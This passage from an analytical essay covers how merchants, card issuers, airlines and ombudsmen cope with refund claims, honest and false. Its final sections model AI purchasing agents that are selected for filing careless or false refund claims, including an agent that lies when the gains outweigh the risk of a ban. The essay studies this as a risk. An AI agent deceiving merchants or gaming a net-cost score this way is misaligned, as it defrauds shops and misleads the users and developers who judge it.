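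Mastercard's equivalent, the First-Party Trust program, requires a merchant to supply one detail about the device, one about delivery, such as an address or email, and a third such as an account login or billing address (Mastercard, *First-party trust program*). The merchant can send them at the time of purchase or after a dispute begins. Total Retail's *Everything Merchants Need to Know About Mastercard's First Party Trust Program* says that Mastercard also uses two earlier purchases without fraud. Sending the data with the payment lets the issuer use it when deciding whether to approve the purchase, and may later help a confused cardholder recognise the purchase. Mastercard announced in *First-Party Trust countering friendly fraud* that it was extending the program to Canada, Latin America, the Caribbean and Asia-Pacific.

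Mekkaoui, in *Fraudster or not?*, argues that these programs favour large platforms because a merchant has to collect the device data before the sale. A small shop that sells to customers without accounts may have nothing to match. She adds that Europe took a different approach. Its law requires customers to authenticate many online payments, for instance in their banking app, and the issuer is then liable for fraud. This makes it hard to claim that a thief used the card, but a buyer who authenticated the payment can still lie about delivery.

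### Why merchants refund disputes they could win

Visa also penalises merchants that attract too many disputes, and this can make it cheaper to pay a false claim than to contest it. According to a fact sheet from Visa (2025), its Acquirer Monitoring Program uses a single monthly ratio for online and other remote purchases:

(fraud reports + disputes) ÷ settled transactions.

Issuers send Visa a fraud report when a cardholder says a payment wasn't theirs. If the cardholder also disputes the charge, the same purchase counts twice, as Justt notes in *Visa VAMP's Tighter Threshold Is Now Live*.

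Since 1 April 2026, Visa has classed a merchant in the US, Canada, the EU or Asia-Pacific as "excessive" if its ratio is at least 1.5% (previously 2.2%) and it has at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in the month. For an acquirer, Visa adds up the figures for all its merchants and classes it as "above standard" from 0.5% and "excessive" from 0.7%.

Few ordinary shops come near 1.5%. In the Kansas City Fed's 2014 data, chargebacks were about 0.016% of purchases, although that average included in-person sales and left out separate fraud reports. Smaller merchants can still face pressure from their acquirer, which has to keep its own average down. Basis Theory's *Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program 2026 Updates* notes that a merchant far below its own limit still counts toward the acquirer's total.

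Visa began imposing fines in October 2025, according to the payments company Checkout.com's help page *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*. TabaPay's *The Next Phase of Visa's VAMP initiative* explains that Visa charges the acquirer, which may pass the cost on to the merchants responsible. Seamless Chex's *Visa Compliance Rules 2026* lists a charge of $8 per dispute or fraud report for merchants classified as excessive, though Visa's fact sheet doesn't list the amounts.

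Winning a dispute through representment doesn't remove it from the ratio. Visa excludes fraud reports that meet the Compelling Evidence rule and disputes that the merchant settles before they become chargebacks, but only if these appear in time for its monthly count.

A hypothetical shop has 100,000 online sales a month, 1,000 disputes and 600 fraud reports, which gives it a ratio of 1.6%. It knows that 200 of the disputes are false and is sure it could win them all. If it contests them, it pays its acquirer a $20 fee on each, or $4,000. Its ratio stays at 1.6%, which is high enough to trigger a further charge of $8 for each of the 1,600 incidents, or $12,800. If it refunds the 200 early instead, its ratio falls to 1.4% and it owes neither charge. For $50 orders, the refunds cost $10,000, compared with $16,800 for contesting and winning every case. Refunding is cheaper for any order below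 $84, before counting staff time or the price of the refund service.

Visa's *Prevent and deflect disputes upstream* advertises tools that let merchants set rules to trigger quick refunds. A shop that automatically refunds every dispute under $50 checks none of them, so it catches no false claims below that amount. Such a rule works only as long as few people know about it. Merchants with good device data can use the Compelling Evidence rule instead, but it covers only some disputes.

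### Opening the parcel

Inspecting returns is the most direct way to deal with a customer who sends back old sneakers in place of new boots. In December 2025, Happy Returns was testing a system called Return Vision, according to PYMNTS. Software flags suspicious parcels, and staff at the company's hubs open them and take photographs. An AI tool compares the photographs with pictures and other information about the product that should be inside. People review the result and make the final decision.

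The tool flagged fewer than 1% of returns, and staff confirmed fraud in 10% of those. The confirmed frauds averaged about $261 each. For every 100,000 returns, that is fewer than 1,000 flagged parcels and fewer than 100 confirmed frauds, worth at most $26,100 in total, or about 26 cents per return.

This is hard to reconcile with the 9% figure that the same company published with the National Retail Federation that year, which would mean 9,000 frauds in 100,000 returns. The system may miss most fraud, since staff don't open every parcel. Fraud may also be less common in Happy Returns' network, because many customers hand over their returns in person and staff scan the item's barcode, which makes it hard to return an empty box. Or merchants may overestimate the problem.

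The company could not show that the customers behind the other 90% of flagged parcels had cheated. If it holds their refunds during the check, then for every fraud it finds, about nine customers wait without good reason. A delay of a few days may be acceptable, but closing accounts based on the same flags would be much harder to justify.

### What honest buyers lose and what they already pay

Consumers object that these measures take something from people who did nothing wrong. Some L.L.Bean customers made this argument in court. Victor Bondi, a Chicago customer, sued within days of the company's announcement that it would shorten its guarantee. Maine Public's *Judge in California Says New L.L. Bean Return Policy Isn't Harmful* (2018) reports that in a similar case in California, William Shirley's lawyer argued that customers had paid a premium for L.L.Bean's products because of the guarantee.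 On this view, shortening it took back part of what they had bought.

According to Bangor Daily News (2019), a federal judge dismissed Shirley's claim because he had suffered no concrete injury. L.L.Bean hadn't refused any return from him and might never do so. Another judge had dismissed Bondi's original complaint the previous June. L.L.Bean had also exempted purchases made before 9 February 2018 if the customer had proof of purchase, though this is little use to someone who threw away the receipt because the guarantee had no time limit. ArentFox Schiff's *Court Denies Return in Dispute Over L.L. Bean's Return Policy* concludes that companies can't apply a new return policy to earlier sales.

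Consumer advocate Edgar Dworsky, who runs the website ConsumerWorld, defended the change, telling the Associated Press that one year was still generous and that unlimited returns invited abuse. One customer quoted by Econsultancy didn't expect to wear the same turtleneck for 20 years but wanted $250 boots to last more than a season. The customer asked the company to say how long its products should last.

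The merchants reply that honest customers already pay for abuse through higher prices. L.L.Bean's chief executive called the old system unfair to honest customers. The company's loss of $250 million over five years averaged $50 million a year, on annual sales of roughly $1.6 billion at the time. If it passed on the whole cost, customers were paying about $3 extra on a $100 jacket. Many people might prefer to save the $3 and give up an unlimited guarantee, but others would consider the guarantee worth the price.

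Merchants that stop abuse don't necessarily pass the savings on to customers. Strong competition may force a shop to lower its prices, but the seller in Chu and colleagues' model raises them. When L.L.Bean shortened its guarantee, it also stopped offering free shipping on orders under $50.

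## What happened when software began filing claims

L.L.Bean blamed abuse when it shortened its guarantee in 2018. That year, American card issuers were also cutting back price protection, though its users were mostly honest. If a buyer's $100 headphones fell to $80 within 60 or 90 days of purchase, the issuer paid the buyer the difference.

To get the $20, the buyer had to notice the new price, find the receipt and send the issuer proof of both prices. Consumer Reports notes that this paperwork used to put people off. Many also didn't know the benefit existed. In May 2015, Ryan asked two Citi cardholders about the bank's version, and neither had heard of it (*Why Does No One Know About Citi's Price Rewind?*, 2015). Citi's explanatory video had 78 views when he first found it.

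Citi had already automated part of the work. After a customer registered a purchase online, the bank spent 60 days searching shops' websites for a lower price. La Raza's *Holiday Shopping Countdown*, a Citi press release, reports that the search found lower prices for 65% of registered products between January and October 2015. But customers still had to remember to register each purchase.

### How Earny worked

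Apps removed that last step. The best known was Earny, whose users linked an email account and a credit card. The app searched the inbox for receipts from about 20 large retailers, tracked each item's price for as long as the card's terms allowed, and filed a claim with the issuer if the price fell. According to The Points Guy, the issuer paid the customer directly, and Earny charged the customer's card 25% of the month's refunds. One of the site's staff received refunds ranging from less than $1 to more than $60.

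Stewart (2018) writes in *Price Protection* that he had filed only a couple of claims in several years, because the process was complex and he didn't follow prices after buying. With Earny he was on course for about $300 in 2018, including $1 back on a book and $5.97 on air filters. He knew he could keep the whole refund by filing himself, but said he wouldn't have bothered.

Suppose 100 customers each buy something that then drops in price, by $60 for ten of them and by $7 for the other 90. If customers don't bother to file for less than $10, only the first ten claim, and the bank refunds $600. If an app files for them, all 100 claim, and the bank refunds $1,230. Refunds roughly double, but the bank has ten times as many claims to process. If each claim costs $5 to handle, the bank's total cost rises from $650 to $1,730.

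### Did the apps kill price protection?

Several news sites and blogs recorded the running totals that Citi published for its programme. The 2015 figures come from Ryan and La Raza, the early 2016 figures from MileValue's *Save $2,500 Per Year with Citi Price Rewind*, the 2017 figures from The Points Guy's *Explosion in Claims Force Changes to Credit Card Price Protection Policies* (2018), and the 2018 figures from One Mile at a Time's *Citi Ending Price Rewind Benefit*. Some of the averages and one of the counts below are calculated from the other numbers.

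| Period | Refunds | Total paid | Average | Cap per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to early May 2015 | Nearly 25,000 | $787,000 | $31 | $300 |
| January to October 2015 | Not given | About $3 million | Not given | $300 |
| January to June 2016 | About 124,000 | $3.0 million | $24 | $500 |
| 2017 | Over 575,000 | $18.7 million | About $33 | $500 |
| 2018 | Nearly 700,000 | Over $17.5 million | About $25 | $500, then $200 from late July |

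Payouts rose from about $300,000 a month in 2015 to nearly $1.6 million a month in 2017. Business Insider quoted an unnamed senior employee at a major card issuer who called the growth in claims across the industry "explosive". In 2018 the issuers began to cut back. Citi lowered its cap per item from $500 to $200 in July. It had also planned to lower its yearly cap from $2,500 to $1,000 that month, but The Points Guy's *Citi Partially Delays the Devaluation of Price Rewind* (2018) reports that it put this off until the end of the year. Chase dropped price protection on 26 August. Citi ended it for purchases made on or after 22 September 2019.

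Bloggers mostly blamed the apps, but the banks pointed to low use. Chase spoke of retiring "lesser used benefits", and Citi cited "sustained low usage" when it ended its programme, according to Surane (2019), in *Citigroup Kills Some Card Perks as It Unveils New Reward Options*. Use could be low across all customers and still grow explosively. If recipients of Citi's 575,000 refunds averaged ten each, they numbered only 57,500, a tiny fraction of the customers of what Surane calls the world's largest credit card issuer.

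The apps can't explain all of Citi's growth, because Citi kept making the programme more generous. Finextra's *Citi Price Rewind offers cardholders refunds on price differences* describes an earlier round of changes in which Citi doubled the search period to 60 days, raised the caps and dropped a rule that the price had to fall by at least $25. By 2016 Citi had raised the caps again.

The size of the refunds also doesn't fit the theory well. Earny's chief executive told PYMNTS that its average refund was $7. At its early 2016 rate, Citi would have paid about 248,000 refunds a year, worth $6 million. In 2017 it paid about 327,000 more refunds than that, worth another $12.7 million, or about $39 each. If small automatic claims had produced most of the growth, the average refund should have fallen, but it rose. The comparison is rough because the 2016 figures leave out the Christmas season and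 Earny's users may have had larger refunds on Citi cards than elsewhere. Still, a good part of the extra money probably went to people who claimed on expensive goods, with or without an app.

Some of those people were resellers. In Stewart's example, a trader buys 100 irons at $30 each. When the price drops to $28, the trader claims $2 on each iron, or $200 in total, while still planning to sell them at a profit.

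Discover is the nearest thing to a test of whether automated claims ended price protection, because its customers had to phone before claiming, so no app could complete the process for them. By May 2018 it had discontinued several other benefits but kept price protection, which someone familiar with the decision described as popular. Within months it announced that price protection would end on 31 October, and its spokeswoman blamed "prolonged low usage". Doctor of Credit's *Discover To Remove Price Protection On October 31st, 2018* still lists automation as a likely cause, since apps could at least alert Discover's customers that a claim was available. But Discover also ended its extended warranties, rental car cover and flight accident insurance that year, and Citi ended free trip insurance along with price protection in 2019. Automation would not explain the end of flight accident insurance.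 Surane notes that issuers were shifting their focus from competing on rewards to profitability, which would explain cuts to every kind of benefit.

American Express improved its extended warranties and its purchase protection, which covers theft and damage, according to The Points Guy's *Amex Improving Extended Warranty, Purchase Protection Benefits* (2018). Consumer Reports describes the company as "boosting its price protection benefit" while its rivals cut theirs, which would make it a counterexample, but Earny didn't file claims under the benefits The Points Guy lists. American Express also reversed most of the improvement from January 2019.

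Capital One bought Paribus, a refund app, and later added price protection to some of its Mastercards, according to Doctor of Credit's *Capital One Adds Price Protection To Their World Mastercards*. It allowed four claims a year of up to $250 each. Under that limit, an app that finds 30 price drops can claim only the best four, so the bank doesn't have to process large numbers of tiny claims. The Points Guy had asked in 2018 why issuers didn't limit the number of claims or set a minimum claim to avoid paying out 42 cents. AwardWallet still lists Capital One as the issuer whose price protection is easiest to get, while Chase's *What is credit card price protection and how does it work?* confirms that Chase offers none.

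The apps probably made price protection more expensive when issuers were looking for benefits to cut, which may be why it was cut before others. The evidence doesn't support the claim that price protection would have survived without the apps.

### Claims that broke no rule

Almost none of these claims were fraudulent. When the price of air filters fell by $5.97, Citi or Chase had promised to pay the difference, and the customer's claim was true. The issuers had offered to pay up to hundreds of dollars per item because they assumed few people would file claims. A benefit priced on that assumption can become unaffordable even if every claim is honest.

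Some claims were opportunistic. NerdWallet's *Discover’s Price Protection Is Latest Credit Card Benefit to Vanish* (2018) describes a man who bought a television at Target for $699 just before Best Buy sold the same model for $399 on Black Friday. He claimed the $300 difference from Discover and avoided the crowds. A reader of One Mile at a Time bought appliances from whichever shop had the best installers, then had Citi refund the difference between that shop's price and the lowest one, offered by a shop that didn't install at all. Neither misstated anything, but both used a benefit meant to spare buyers regret as a reason not to shop around.

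Until May 2016, Amazon often refunded the difference to customers who asked after a price dropped within seven days of their order. It then stopped, telling the news site Recode that it had never had such a policy except for televisions. PYMNTS's *Is Amazon Ready To Up The Ante On Dynamic Pricing?* reports that Recode heard that Amazon stopped because services such as Paribus and Earny were applying for these refunds automatically. Engadget's *Amazon no longer offers refunds for after-the-sale price drops* (2016) adds that Amazon objected to these services asking for customers' login details, which is a fair concern regardless of how much the refunds cost.

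### Delayed flights

Airlines face the same problem with compensation they are legally required to pay. Under EU Regulation 261 of 2004, passengers can claim €250 to €600, depending on distance, when an airline cancels a flight at short notice without an extraordinary reason. In 2009 the EU's Court of Justice extended this to delays of three hours or more. Many passengers never claimed, so firms such as Flightright and AirHelp began filing claims for them. These firms check flight records automatically and take a share of the compensation. AirHelp has charged 35%, or about half if the case goes to court.

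In Germany, the judges' association counted about 125,000 new passenger cases in 2023 at local courts near the main airports. The Frankfurt court tested its own software, Frauke, which suggests passages for judgments in these repetitive cases. Strikes and staff shortages also delayed many flights in those years, so the claims firms weren't the only reason for the rise in cases.

Some airlines tried to bypass the firms. Ryanair began paying passengers directly, leaving the law firm Bott & Co to collect its fee from its own clients. The UK Supreme Court ruled for Bott in 2022, by three to two. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that an airline's terms can't stop passengers from transferring their claims to a company.

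Airlines have also lobbied for a weaker regulation. In March 2013 the European Commission proposed raising the three-hour threshold to at least five hours. The 2009 ruling and the cost of caring for passengers stranded by the 2010 volcanic ash cloud are much likelier reasons for this than the claims firms, since AirHelp was only a few months old. The proposal stalled until June 2025, when national governments agreed on four hours for shorter flights and six for longer ones, with payments of €300 and €500. In January 2026 the European Parliament voted to keep three hours, so the two sides had to negotiate. The Parliament also wanted airlines to send affected passengers a pre-filled claim form, which would reduce the need for claims firms.

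### A fee for complaining on someone else's behalf

Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between consumers and financial firms. It is free for consumers, and until April 2025 it was also free for the lawyers and claims companies who represented some of them. Until then, the bank or lender generally paid a case fee of £650 whether it won or lost. A representative could therefore file a weak complaint at no risk, and a lender could save money by settling any complaint worth less than £650.

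The ombudsman had dealt with bulk claims before, when it received more than two million complaints about payment protection insurance, which banks had widely mis-sold. In the year to March 2025 it received about 306,000 complaints in total, up from about 199,000 the year before. Professional representatives brought roughly half of them. Many were about car loans and unaffordable lending. The ombudsman upheld about a quarter of represented complaints and more than a third of those consumers brought themselves.

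Since 1 April 2025, representatives have paid £250 for each case after their first ten in a year. They get £175 back if the consumer wins, and the lender's fee falls by £175 if the consumer loses. Each side therefore pays more if it loses than if it wins, whereas previously the outcome didn't affect what either side paid.

A representative that keeps 30% of any compensation would earn £225 on a £1,000 claim if it wins, after paying a £75 fee, and lose £250 if it doesn't. It therefore needs a better than 53% chance of winning to expect a profit, which should discourage weak complaints. But on a £200 claim its share is only £60, which is less than the fee, so it would turn down the customer however good the case. The customer can still complain for free, but only if they are willing to do it alone.

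Complaints from representatives fell sharply after the fee began, though partly for other reasons. Representatives had hurried to file before the deadline, and the Financial Conduct Authority had suspended the usual time limit for lenders to answer many car finance complaints while it worked out an industry-wide compensation scheme. Customers can't normally go to the ombudsman until the lender has answered or run out of time.

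### Thousands of arbitrations at once

American companies created the conditions for the last case themselves. Many have contract clauses that require customers and workers to settle disputes through individual private arbitration and forbid them to join a class action. Few people will go to arbitration on their own over $100, so the clauses kept most small claims from being filed. Companies usually promised to pay most of the arbitration fees so that courts would accept the clauses.

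In 2019 the law firm Keller Lenkner filed 6,250 arbitration demands against the delivery company DoorDash for couriers who said it had misclassified them as contractors. At $1,900 per case, DoorDash owed the American Arbitration Association (AAA) nearly $12 million before any arbitrator had considered a claim. It refused to pay and tried to settle through a class action instead. Federal judge William Alsup pointed out the irony and ordered it to arbitrate with most of the couriers. Uber later faced more than 31,000 demands over delivery fees it had waived for Black-owned restaurants, and an AAA bill of about $91 million. In 2022 a New York appeal court refused to block the fees because Uber had chosen the arbitration system.

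Amazon responded by removing its customer arbitration clause in 2021, after about 75,000 demands over Alexa recordings. Other companies wrote clauses requiring similar claims to be handled in batches. In 2024 a federal appeals court refused to enforce Ticketmaster's version because it was too unfair to customers. The American Arbitration Association changed its fees in January 2024. The two sides in a mass filing now pay a combined $11,250 to begin, and an arbitrator can settle shared preliminary questions before the fees for individual cases are due. Lawyers must also affirm that the details of each claim are correct to the best of their knowledge.

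Software helped the law firms sign up and manage thousands of clients, but the pressure on companies came from the fee for each case. Companies settled, so whether the claims were valid often remained unknown. Uber disclosed in 2019 that it expected to pay between $146 million and $170 million to settle with most of the roughly 60,000 drivers who had filed demands or planned to file them.

### Valid claims and false ones

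In each case, someone had made a promise that was affordable partly because claiming was a nuisance, and an intermediary took over the claiming for a fee. The filing cost c fell to almost nothing. REKK, the refund service that Amazon sued, charged about 30% for the same convenience, close to what Earny and AirHelp charged, but its customers were seeking refunds for tablets they had received.

Better evidence works against REKK, but it would not have stopped Earny, whose claims rested on a receipt and a published price. It might even have helped Earny by making claims quicker to approve. To pay less on valid claims, a company has to change the promise, limit the number of claims or make claims harder to file again.

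The distinction is less clear for the ombudsman and for arbitration, where intermediaries mixed strong claims with weak ones and the other side paid a fee for both. Weak claims aren't lies, but like false claims, they benefit from costing the defendant more to check than to pay. The ombudsman's new fee deals with this quite neatly. Every representative pays £75, which raises c for good and bad claims alike, while the other £175 applies only to claims that lose.

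How much the payer could change the terms depended on who had set them. Chase withdrew price protection, a free card benefit, with a few months' notice. Airlines have been trying since 2013 to raise the statutory threshold in Regulation 261, and courts held DoorDash and Uber to contracts the companies had written themselves. Most marketplace guarantees, and the card networks' promise to refund undelivered debit card purchases, are closer to price protection than to Regulation 261 in how easily the payer can change them.

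## Would selection favour AI agents that claim refunds over agents that avoid mistakes?

Earny and AirHelp filed claims for customers who had already bought something. A purchasing agent also picks the product and the seller, so it can save its user money either by avoiding bad purchases or by getting the money back afterwards. If refunds are easy to get, a careless agent that claims often could look like a better shopper than a careful one. People might then train, sell and choose more agents like it without intending to exploit buyer protection.

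### The argument

The argument has five premises.

1. People judge purchasing agents by their net cost to the user, including the cost of mistakes.
2. Refunds reduce that net cost.
3. Claiming a refund costs less than taking the care to avoid needing one.
4. Whoever judges the agent doesn't separate valid claims from false ones.
5. Agents that score better become more common.

Carelessness would spread even if the judge could spot every false claim, because a careless agent's claims can all be true and it still scores better than an agent that spent money to avoid the problem. False claims would spread only if the fourth premise also holds, because a false claim improves an agent's score only if the judge credits the refund as if the claim were honest.

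### A careless agent and a careful one

Suppose two agents buy items priced at $100. The careless agent ends up with something worthless 10% of the time. The careful agent does so 2% of the time, but its care adds $3 to each purchase. Without buyer protection, the careless agent's mistakes cost its user an average of 0.10 × $100 = $10 per purchase, on top of the price. The careful agent's user pays an average of $3 + 0.02 × $100 = $5 on top of the price, so the careful agent is the better choice.

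Now suppose a marketplace refunds every bad purchase in full, and filing a claim costs $1. The careless agent costs its user 0.10 × $1 = $0.10 per purchase, and the careful one costs $3 + 0.02 × $1 = $3.02. The careless agent is now cheaper for its user, although neither agent has lied. The total cost per purchase, including losses to whoever funds the refunds, is $10.10 for the careless agent and $5.02 for the careful one.

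Suppose the careless agent also files false claims on 5% of its purchases, and shops pay 80% of them. Each false claim brings in 0.8 × $100 − $1 = $79 on average, or $3.95 when spread over all purchases. The agent's net cost falls to $0.10 − $3.95 = −$3.85, so its user pays less in total than the price of the goods.

| Net cost to the user per $100 purchase | Careless agent | Careful agent |
|---|---|---|
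| No protection | $10.00 | $5.00 |
| Full refunds, honest claims only | $0.10 | $3.02 |
| Full refunds, plus false claims on 5% of purchases | −$3.85 | −$0.93 |

The last row shows that a careful agent could also lie and gain just as much from it. Because carelessness and lying are separate behaviours, stopping every false claim would still leave the careless agent $2.92 ahead.

The guarantee doesn't have to be perfect to reverse the ranking. Let u be what a mistake costs the user after any refund, including the trouble of claiming. The careful agent makes eight fewer mistakes in every 100 purchases, so its care is worth $3 only if

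0.08u > 3,

which means that u must be more than $37.50. If the marketplace repaid 60% of each loss, u would be $41 and the careful agent would win. At 70%, u would be $31 and the careless agent would win.

The assumption that care costs more than claiming may not hold. With full refunds, care is worthwhile only if it costs less than eight cents per purchase, and software may soon be able to read a seller's reviews for less than that. But care can also mean paying more to a reliable seller. Hui, Jin and Liu found a premium of about 3% for eBay's Top Rated badge, which would be $3 on this purchase, and cheaper computing won't reduce it.

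### Training, developers and users

Selection can apply to software as well as to living things. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) uses three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Purchasing agents would easily meet all three, since companies would offer different ones, build new versions from old ones and copy whatever sold well. The conditions don't determine which habits spread, because that depends on who chooses between the agents and what those choosers can see.

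Training is the fastest kind of selection. An agent attempts thousands of shopping tasks and receives a score for each. An algorithm then adjusts the agent's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This process can produce a careless agent even if nobody intends it to.

The result depends heavily on when the scoring stops. If it stops at checkout, the score leaves out both mistakes and refunds, and the careless agent wins by $3 even without buyer protection. If the developer deducts points for every wrong item, refunded or not, the careful agent can win. Refunds change which agent wins only if the developer follows each purchase long enough to see the refund and counts it in the agent's favour. Refunds from real shops can take weeks, so developers have a practical reason to train agents in simulated shops.

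Developers also select agents when they decide which version to release and how many sellers it should check before buying. If users pay a flat monthly fee, the developer pays for the computing behind every extra check, while merchants bear most of the cost of mistakes. A developer that takes a share of refunds, as Earny did, has a more direct incentive to favour the careless agent. With a 25% fee, it would earn $2.50 per purchase from the careless agent's honest claims and only $0.50 from the careful agent's. Users would still prefer the careless agent, which would cost them $2.60 per purchase including the fee, compared with $3.52 for the careful agent.

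Users select agents by choosing them, keeping them or recommending them to friends, but they probably see the least of what the agents do. Someone who makes ten purchases a month with the careless agent gets about one $100 refund a month, perhaps with a cheerful message about the money recovered. The careful agent's user gets one such message every five months and never learns about the bad purchases the agent avoided. Hendrycks points out that a product can spread by only appearing useful, and the careless agent would look even better than it is.

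### Fewer rules and more options

The part of the argument about false claims is a specific case of one that Hendrycks makes. He expects agents with weak constraints to outperform agents with strong ones because they have more options. An agent that can break the law may rarely do so, but it will do better when breaking the law helps it and nobody notices. In the example, an agent that never lies costs its user $0.10 per purchase, while one that lies when the odds are good earns its user $3.85. *Evolving Deception* (2026) gives the idea some experimental support, since its competing agents drifted towards deception even where honest strategies could succeed.

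Hendrycks also argues that competition could produce selfish AIs that people can't control. Boudry and Friederich dispute this in *The Selfish Machine?*. They argue that wild animals are selfish because of blind selection, whereas people decide which AI systems to build, copy and discard. They compare this to dog breeding. Most breeders wanted gentle, obedient dogs and got them, and those who wanted fighting dogs got those too. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which an open environment does the selecting. Purchasing agents clearly fit the breeder scenario for now.

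This is a good reply to fears of an AI takeover, but it doesn't help a shop much. A fighting dog can be perfectly obedient to its owner, and so could an agent that cheats shops for its user's benefit. Boudry and Friederich accept that a domesticated system isn't necessarily safe, but they expect developers to weed out systems that show signs of deceit. That is plausible when the developer notices the deceit and dislikes it.

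Boudry argues in a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, that a "deceptive" language model has no stake in deceiving anyone once it is in use, because succeeding at deception doesn't affect how widely the model spreads. He quotes Eric Drexler's point that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems struggling to survive. Purchasing agents could be an exception. If a developer trains the next version on successful claims, or if users switch to the agent that gets the highest refunds, then successful deception does affect which behaviour spreads, even if the agent doesn't want anything.

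### Hiring someone less generous

Most shoppers don't lie to get refunds, but they could still choose an agent that does if they pick it for its low cost without asking how it achieves it. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, studied a similar choice in three laboratory experiments. Some participants repeatedly decided how much money to share with a recipient, while others hired human agents to decide for them. Recipients received significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

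The people hiring agents tended to choose those who shared least. This let them take nearly all the money without personally turning anyone down, much as a user could choose the shopping app with the lowest net cost without personally lying to a shop. Because they hired repeatedly, agents who shared generously risked losing clients, so selection by users favoured less generous agents without anyone having to tell an agent to be mean.

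The comparison has limits. The experiment's rules allowed keeping the money, while lying about a parcel is fraud, and some people who would accept a stingy agent would surely object to a dishonest one. The recipients also had little power, whereas a shop can close a customer's account. In a related experiment by Bartling and Fischbacher, participants could punish unfair decisions, and delegating then led to fair outcomes about as often as deciding in person.

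Delegation can also make people more cooperative. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) gave 40 units of play money to each member of six-person groups. Each group had to put at least 120 units into a common fund over ten rounds or face a 90% chance of losing whatever its members had left. Eight of 12 groups succeeded when people played for themselves, compared with 13 of 15 when each person picked a simple program to play for them.

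With so few groups, that difference could easily be due to chance. The game also gave everyone a reason to contribute, because the whole group suffered if it missed the target. A user whose agent cheats a distant shop bears almost none of the loss, so that situation is closer to the one Hamman and colleagues studied. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) still lists as an open question whether delegating to AI makes people more or less honest.

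### What a mistake costs besides money

A refund doesn't give the buyer a working pair of headphones. Even if the agent fills in the form, the user may have to repack the item, take it to a post office and wait for a replacement. If we count the trouble as $9 and the delay as $10, and add the $1 filing cost, each mistake costs the user $20. By avoiding eight mistakes in 100 purchases, the careful agent saves its user $1.60 per purchase, which still doesn't justify spending $3.

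But if a user would pay $50 to avoid receiving a broken birthday present the day before the party, care is worth $4 per purchase and selection favours the careful agent. On this argument, agents would be careless with phone cables and other things that people can wait for, and more careful with presents, medicines and parts for a car that won't start. A sensible developer could build an agent that adjusts its care to the purchase.

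The inconvenience that an agent's mistakes cause users is probably the best natural check on carelessness, because users feel it themselves and don't need anyone to prove a claim false. It works well when users choose which agents to keep using. A training score that counts only dollars leaves out this inconvenience unless the developer assigns a dollar value to the user's time and disappointment. Inconvenience also does nothing to prevent false claims for goods that arrived in perfect order, because the user already has the right item.

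### Bans and lawsuits

A shop that catches an agent lying can close the user's account. Over 100 purchases, the lying agent files five false claims, has one claim refused and gains $395 after filing costs. If the shop closes the account after that refusal, then by the condition given earlier for a profitable false claim, lying is still profitable unless the account is worth more than $395 to the user. An agent might make this comparison itself, since one of Hendrycks's examples of a weak constraint allows an agent to "risk getting caught if the fines do not exceed the profits".

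Shops rarely know which claims are false, so they often look at how many a customer makes. In the example, the careless but honest agent claims on 10% of purchases. The careful but dishonest agent claims on 7%, made up of 2% for real mistakes and 5% for false claims. A shop that closed the accounts of its most frequent claimants would therefore ban the honest agent's users first. Bans could be quite effective against carelessness but fail to stop an agent that makes a moderate number of false claims.

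Over 100 purchases, the careless honest agent saves its user $292 compared with the careful one. If the account is worth $1,000, the careless agent remains the better choice unless it raises the chance of a ban by more than 29 percentage points.

Bans also affect selection slowly. A developer that scores each purchase separately won't see an account closure six months later. The user loses the account, while the same agent keeps shopping for everyone else. The agent's reputation will suffer if enough users complain, but they may not blame the agent if the shop didn't tell them why it banned them.

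The developer has more to lose if a retailer can trace false claims to it. Amazon's suits against REKK and RBK partly targeted operators it couldn't identify. A well-known company whose agent made false claims for millions of users would be much easier to find and have more money to pay damages. Retailers could also block its agents from their sites. It's hard to believe that a large AI company would knowingly accept that risk for a few dollars per purchase.

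Building a careless agent carries much less risk of this kind, because a retailer can hardly sue a company whose agent shops badly but reports the results truthfully. Not every developer will be large and cautious, though. A refund service like REKK already sells false claims openly and could run its own agent. Even careful companies may concentrate on other dangers. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) notes that AI companies have put in place guardrails against some catastrophic outcomes, but that no comparable constraints prevent anyone from optimising language models for sales tasks.

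### Penalising false claims in training

Developers can also train an agent not to lie. This is fairly simple in a simulated shop, because the developer decides whether each parcel arrives and can check every claim. A false claim in the example brings in $79 on average, so an $80 penalty for each one would be enough to make honesty score higher.

False claims are harder to recognise in records from real shops. If the developer can recognise only one in ten, the penalty has to rise above $790. A penalty that large could also discourage valid claims. A valid claim is worth $99 after the filing cost, so if the developer wrongly penalised more than about one in eight, the agent would score better by never claiming, and its users would lose refunds they were owed.

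The model's developer may not see the claims. One company may train the model, another may build the shopping app, and a user may connect the app to a personal email account. The model's developer might process the text of a claim without learning whether the shop paid it. If the user runs the model on their own computer, the developer sees nothing. The shop sees the claim but may not know which agent wrote it, in which case it can complain only to the customer.

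Neither a developer nor a bank can tell from a claim whether the parcel came, and often the agent doesn't know either. Suppose the tracking record shows a delivery, but the user hasn't mentioned receiving anything. The agent could ask, which takes the user's time, or just file a claim. If the refund is $100 and filing costs $1, filing makes money on average whenever the chance of success is above 1%, ignoring any penalty. Selection on net cost would therefore favour agents that file in doubtful cases without checking.

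Some of those claims would be false even though nobody had lied. Training against deliberate lies wouldn't remove them, because the agent had no information that the claim was false. The developer would have to reward the agent for checking first, which again means extra work to avoid mistakes, this time at the refund stage. Such carelessness seems a more likely source of false claims from respectable companies' agents than outright fraud.

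### Would anyone want an agent that can't cheat?

Ao and Wu (2026) point out in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* that a constraint can be an advantage as well as a handicap, because other people behave differently towards someone who can't cheat them. Hendrycks's argument treats it only as a handicap. In Ao and Wu's model, people meet in random pairs and can cooperate or cheat. In their example payoffs, both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

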